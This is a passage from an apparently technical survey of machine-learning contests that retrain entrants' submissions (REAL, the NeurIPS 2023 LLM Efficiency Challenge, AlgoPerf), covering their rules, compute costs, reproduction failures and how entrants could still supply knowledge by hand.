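Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that the restrictions as a whole had narrowed the active field to people already highly skilled in reinforcement learning. They worried that a contest that is too hard to enter demoralizes many potential participants. For 2021 they therefore added the open track to ease entrants into the research track. They closed it a few weeks before the research track's first round ended so that teams had time to switch.

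Submissions more than doubled that year, although fewer teams and fewer individuals took part. Several participants thanked the organizers for making the contest more inclusive and said getting started had been too difficult in earlier years. The number of entries scoring above zero in the harder research track stayed at 36, so the easier track does not seem to have drawn successful teams away from it or brought more in.

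Besides the open track, the organizers added browser-based notebooks, a video guide to submitting, office hours and an online workshop. These could have raised the number of submissions without any change to the rules. Kanervisto and colleagues still recommend that other contests offer an easier track alongside the hard one, with larger prizes in the hard track to encourage entrants to move up.

Procgen's organizers retrained every submission and still received far more submissions than any of the MineRL contests. Procgen had 545 registered participants, about half as many as MineRL in 2019, but more than seven times as many submissions. Quick results alone can't explain the difference, because Procgen's games were also easier to run and participants had cloud credit and a working baseline. Procgen does show that people will submit often to a contest that retrains their code, at least when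 a training run takes hours instead of days.

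## Retraining in robotics, language-model and optimizer competitions

Organizers have also retrained entries in contests unrelated to Minecraft or Procgen. In REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning), which began in 2019, a simulated robot arm explores a table before anyone gives it a task. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page for the contest gives the rules. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to adapt a language model in one day on one graphics processor. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of AlgoPerf, the engineering consortium MLCommons's contest between training algorithms. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results.

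| Contest | Hardware | Cap on training | Training the organizers ran | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL 2019 | Google cloud machines | A fixed amount of simulated time | Round-two entries (six finalists) | No count found |
| LLM Efficiency Challenge 2023 | One A100 or one RTX 4090 | 24 hours | Top ten entries in each of two tracks | No reported run over the limit, but more than half of all submitted containers did not build |
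| AlgoPerf, 2025 results | Eight V100s | 2 to 22 hours per task; three times as long for self-tuning entries | 17 algorithms on 14 tasks | 64 of 238 results missed the target; 9 more crashed |
| AlgoPerf, 2026 results | Four A100s | 1 to 27 hours per task | 13 algorithms on nine tasks | 61 of 117 results missed the target |

### A robot arm without a task

In REAL's first phase, the arm can push around a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle on a table with a shelf, and it gets no reward. In *REAL-X*, Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) give the budget for this exploration as 15 million steps of 5 simulated milliseconds each, or 20.83 hours. That is nearly twice as many steps as MineRL's sample cap allowed but less than a fifth as much simulated time. In the second phase, the arm attempts 50 goals. For each one, the organizers show it an image of the objects, and it has 50 seconds to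 reproduce their arrangement, which is too little time to learn much.

An object that ends up *d* metres from its place in the goal image scores exp(−*cd*) points. The organizers set *c* to about 13.9 so that an object 10 centimetres away scores 0.25. At 20 centimetres, it scores 0.06. A perfect arrangement of three objects scores 3 points, and the final score is the average over the 50 goals.

In round one of the 2019 REAL contest, teams trained the robot arm on their own machines and the organizers ran only the second phase. In round two, the organizers ran both phases, so the arm had to explore from scratch on their machines. In 2020, the organizers ran both phases only for the final evaluation, according to AIcrowd's *REAL2020 starter kit*. The contest had 75 subscribers and six finalists in its first year, according to *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020).

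The rules were meant to keep knowledge of the task out of the exploration phase. A "Golden Rule" barred teams from training the arm with the scoring function or any variant of it. AIcrowd concedes that anyone who had read the contest page could easily write a reward for grasping and moving objects, but entries that used one could not win. In round one, teams could still hardwire object recognition or use a pretrained network for it. Only entries that fully followed the spirit of the rules could enter round two, and the organizers planned to read the code of every final submission.

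MineRL's agents received a reward at each milestone, so they could learn which items mattered. REAL withheld both the reward and the goals, and code written for one arrangement would not help with the other 49. But entrants knew that every goal would be an arrangement of the same few objects, so a designer could reward the arm whenever an object moved somewhere new. This is a form of curiosity, which the rules encouraged. It is also close to practising the task, and is hard to distinguish from using a variant of the scoring function.

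Later editions officially allowed part of this help at the Easy Level, where a program could read the objects' positions directly and use ready-made arm movements with adjustable parameters. At the Difficult Level, it had to work from pixels and joint angles.

The organizers had little successful learning to check in 2019. Cartoni, Montella and colleagues describe their own later programs as the first to score above chance, which implies that none of the finalists had. AIcrowd's leaderboard lists a top score of 0.242 and three entries tied at 0.235, perhaps because those three arms didn't move the objects. Rerunning an arm's exploration provides very little evidence of whether learning can be reproduced if the arm has learned nothing useful.

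### One model, one GPU, one day

Entrants in the LLM Efficiency Challenge started from a pretrained language model, chosen from an approved list, rather than from random weights. They fine-tuned it within 24 hours on a single graphics processor, either an A100 with 40 GB of memory or a 4090 with 24 GB. They could use openly available data or generate data with another language model, but not with OpenAI's ChatGPT or GPT-4.

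The contest drew 182 teams and 225 submissions. Teams first uploaded a trained model and the code to run it. The ten best in each track then had to submit their complete training code, and an organizer ran it, including the parts that assembled the data. *Birbal* (Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh, 2024), a paper on a winning entry, lists this check as the third of four stages, just before the final scoring.

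Saroufim and colleagues report that all the top-ten solutions they reproduced finished within the limit. Most took 15 to 20 hours, but two took only about two hours. At the rental prices they quote, a run cost roughly $7 on a 4090 or $20 on an A100, compared with about $130 for a six-day MineRL run. However, they do not make clear whether there were finalists whose training they could not reproduce, and they do not publish the retrained models' scores next to those of the uploaded ones.

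Getting the code to run was the larger problem. More than half of the submitted containers failed to build, mostly because entrants had not specified package versions and two popular libraries had since changed. Other submissions referred to files that existed only on the entrant's computer. The organizers put a lot of work into repairing entries by hand. This was fair to the teams, but although a repaired entry shows that the method works, it doesn't show that a stranger could have run the original submission.

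#### Tasks published after the deadline

The organizers scored the models on two sets of tasks. They published the open set when the contest began and the closed set after submissions ended. The closed set counted for two-thirds of the final score.

Within each set, an entry's score was the geometric mean of its win rates, the shares of rivals it beat on each measure. A geometric mean is lower when results are uneven. An entry with win rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.6, while one with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 scores about 0.50, although their ordinary averages are the same. A model fitted narrowly to a few tasks would therefore be at a disadvantage even if it did extremely well on them.

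Some entries did well on the open tasks but no better than chance on the closed ones. The correlation between entries' open and closed scores was 0.18 in the A100 track and −0.08 in the 4090 track, and the winners did not have the highest open scores. Saroufim and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to the open tasks or that the two sets tested different skills.

The correlations are weak evidence for either. If each covers about ten finalists, the A100 figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The organizers had also selected the finalists by their open scores, which reduced the variation in those scores and could weaken any correlation. Some entries fell to chance level, which is better evidence of overfitting.

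#### Choosing the data instead of writing the rule

The top teams all used standard fine-tuning libraries instead of writing their own code, and focused on settings and, above all, data. The winners of both tracks first tested which base models did well on the open tasks. They then mixed existing question-and-answer collections to resemble those tasks in content and format, removed material that might overlap with the test questions, and checked each mixture against the open tasks.

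A team's choice of training data can serve much the same purpose as hard-coding in a game agent. For example, a team that expects multiple-choice questions requiring a one-letter answer can collect thousands of examples in that format and train on them. The code then contains no rule about letters, but the team has still decided how the model will behave. Like a hand-written rule, that decision survives retraining, because the data are part of the submission.

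MineRL's organizers supplied the demonstrations and could re-render them with new artwork before retraining. In this contest, replacing the data would have removed most of the teams' work, so the closed tasks had to be the main safeguard. They are a reasonable safeguard because a mixture that teaches the model only the format of the open questions should do badly on them. A mixture that teaches something more general should do well, since good data, unlike an if-statement, can improve a model on questions its designer never thought of.

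The 24-hour limit also didn't cover the search for a good mixture of training data. Park, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge*, fitted a 70-billion-parameter model onto the permitted A100. They assembled training data from open sources and benchmark tests, and chose the final mixture by trying several. The organizers ran a chat program that scored models on part of the open set, and entrants used it for over 700 successful evaluations. This helped entrants without suitable hardware, but it gave everyone more chances to fit their models to the open tasks.

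The runner-up in the 4090 track hard-coded its choice of model, using text-matching patterns to recognize the type of question and pass it to one of several specialized models. The MineRL equivalent would be a hand-written controller that chooses among sub-policies, which the diamond contest banned from its first year.

### Timing a training algorithm

AlgoPerf entrants submit a training algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, and never a trained network. The organizers use the algorithm to train networks they have chosen on their own data. The tasks, called workloads, include classifying images, transcribing speech, translating text and predicting which advertisements people will click.

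In the first competition, an entry consisted of four functions, which updated the weights, set up what the algorithm had to remember, selected the next training examples, and set the batch size (the number of examples processed at once). Entrants could set only the batch size separately for each workload. They could not alter the network, so any speedup had to come from the training algorithm or its implementation.

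For each workload, the organizers set a target quality on data held back from training and measure how long the network takes to reach it. An entry that doesn't reach the target within the time limit earns no points for that workload. Otherwise, let *r* be its time divided by the fastest entry's time. The entry earns (4 − *r*)/3 points, or none if *r* exceeds 4, and its score is the average over all workloads. (The organizers describe this as the area under a curve, which is equivalent.) The 2026 winner, a PyTorch version of the Schedule-Free AdamW algorithm, took about 3.4 times as long as the fastest entry on a chemistry workload, so it earned about 0.2 points there.

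When targets are all-or-nothing, the ranking depends on where the organizers set them. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues recalculated the 2026 scores with every target 10 percent easier. The winner fell to third, and an entry named AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second.

#### Five settings or one

The first competition had two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, an entrant supplied one range or list of settings for all workloads. The organizers ran five of these settings and kept the fastest result. They did this five times with different seeds and took the median. Under self-tuning, the entry had to use a single setting or adjust its settings during the run, and time spent adjusting counted as part of the run.

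Taking the median makes it much harder to score by luck. A procedure that succeeds in 20 percent of its runs has a 67 percent chance of at least one success in five, but only a 6 percent chance of getting the three or more that a valid median requires. On one image workload in the 2025 results, four entries under external tuning, including the organizers' baseline, reached the target at least once, but only one did so often enough to score. Under MineRL's rule of counting the best run, all four would have scored.

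The original design allowed 20 settings instead of five. With 20, an entrant could have tailored one to each of the eight published workloads, so the algorithm would not have had to be general. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues cut the number mainly to save computing, but they also mention the risk of overfitting to the workloads.

#### Altered networks

After submissions closed, the organizers drew six altered workloads, with changes such as a different activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies) or a different way of rescaling signals inside the network. An entry that failed on an altered workload lost its score on the corresponding original. Entries lost nine scores this way across the two sets of rules, but the rankings would have changed little without the altered workloads, apart from two entries swapping places.

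Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues concluded that the benefits of the altered workloads probably did not justify the resources they required, and recommended replacing them with one or two new published workloads. They also acknowledged that the prospect of unseen workloads may have kept entrants from overfitting. The results would not show this deterrent effect, so the altered workloads' small effect on the ranking does not prove that they were useless.

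#### The bill

Scoring the first competition took 4,270 training runs and about 49,240 hours, or five and a half years, on a machine with eight V100s. At the $3.06 per V100 hour used earlier for Procgen, that would cost about $1.2 million. The runs covered 17 algorithms, including two baselines, although the organizers count 18 submissions.

They therefore recommended shorter time limits and a cut from five repetitions to three; the cut in repetitions alone would save 40 percent. The 2026 results use three repetitions, and self-tuning entries get one and a half times the base limit instead of three times.

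#### Two programs for the same algorithm

Training times can be compared fairly only if the machine does the same work for every entry apart from the training algorithm. AlgoPerf accepts entries in two programming frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, so the organizers had to write every workload twice. The frameworks differed in small defaults, such as how they set a network's initial weights and which version of a common formula they use. One speech workload ran twice as fast in PyTorch because PyTorch had specialized code for one type of network. Without PyTorch's newer features, gaps between the frameworks could reach 60 percent. By the time of the first results, the organizers had reduced most gaps to 12 percent or less.

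Large speed gaps between PyTorch and JAX reappeared in 2026. The PyTorch version of the winning algorithm took about 2.4 times as long per step as the JAX version on one image workload, but less than a fifth as long on that same speech workload. The organizers had switched off the faster JAX code for the speech workload because of a bug, and they are still investigating the image workloads. Although the two versions are essentially the same algorithm, the PyTorch version came first with a score of 0.57 and the JAX version fifth with 0.44.

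An entry's name can also mislead. The entry that placed second in 2026 was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past updates to AdamW, a standard algorithm. Its designers set the slow average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads lasted between 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so it was barely used. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues call the entry a very well-tuned AdamW. A different entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

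### What entrants could still supply by hand

| Contest | What the organizers withheld or changed | What entrants could supply |
|---|---|---|
| REAL, round two | The reward and the exact goals | A way of exploring suited to movable objects |
| LLM Efficiency Challenge | The closed tasks | The choice of base model and data; hand-written switches between models |
| AlgoPerf, 2025 results | Small changes to six of the networks | Settings tuned in advance on the published workloads; a batch size for each workload |

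Of the three contests, REAL's final round gave entrants the least opportunity to supply knowledge by hand. They could guess the kind of goal but could not prepare for a particular one, and the code review covered some of the other ways to supply knowledge. The LLM challenge allowed the most hand-supplied knowledge, since a team could choose every example its model learned from.

AlgoPerf entrants choose only numerical settings by hand, but those settings can affect the score more than the code does. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues compared two 2026 entries based on the same algorithm, Muon, which scored 0.28 in JAX and 0.42 in PyTorch. Moving the JAX entry to PyTorch and splitting its calculations across the GPUs raised its score by only 0.03. Giving it the PyTorch entry's settings added another 0.11.

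Requiring one setting for every workload limits this kind of help. The same team tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms on all nine workloads. Each algorithm's best single setting achieved only 42 to 66 percent of the speed score it could reach with a separate setting for each workload. But, as in Procgen, an entrant can search for that single setting outside the competition without using the budget.

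Self-tuning is the only arrangement among these contests that counts an entry's tuning during the run toward its time, and the results show why entrants prefer to tune beforehand. In the first competition, an entry called NadamW Sequential tried three settings one after another while being timed. It was slower than the organizers' baseline, which used one fixed setting, on all six of the original workloads where both reached the target. The winner also used one fixed setting.
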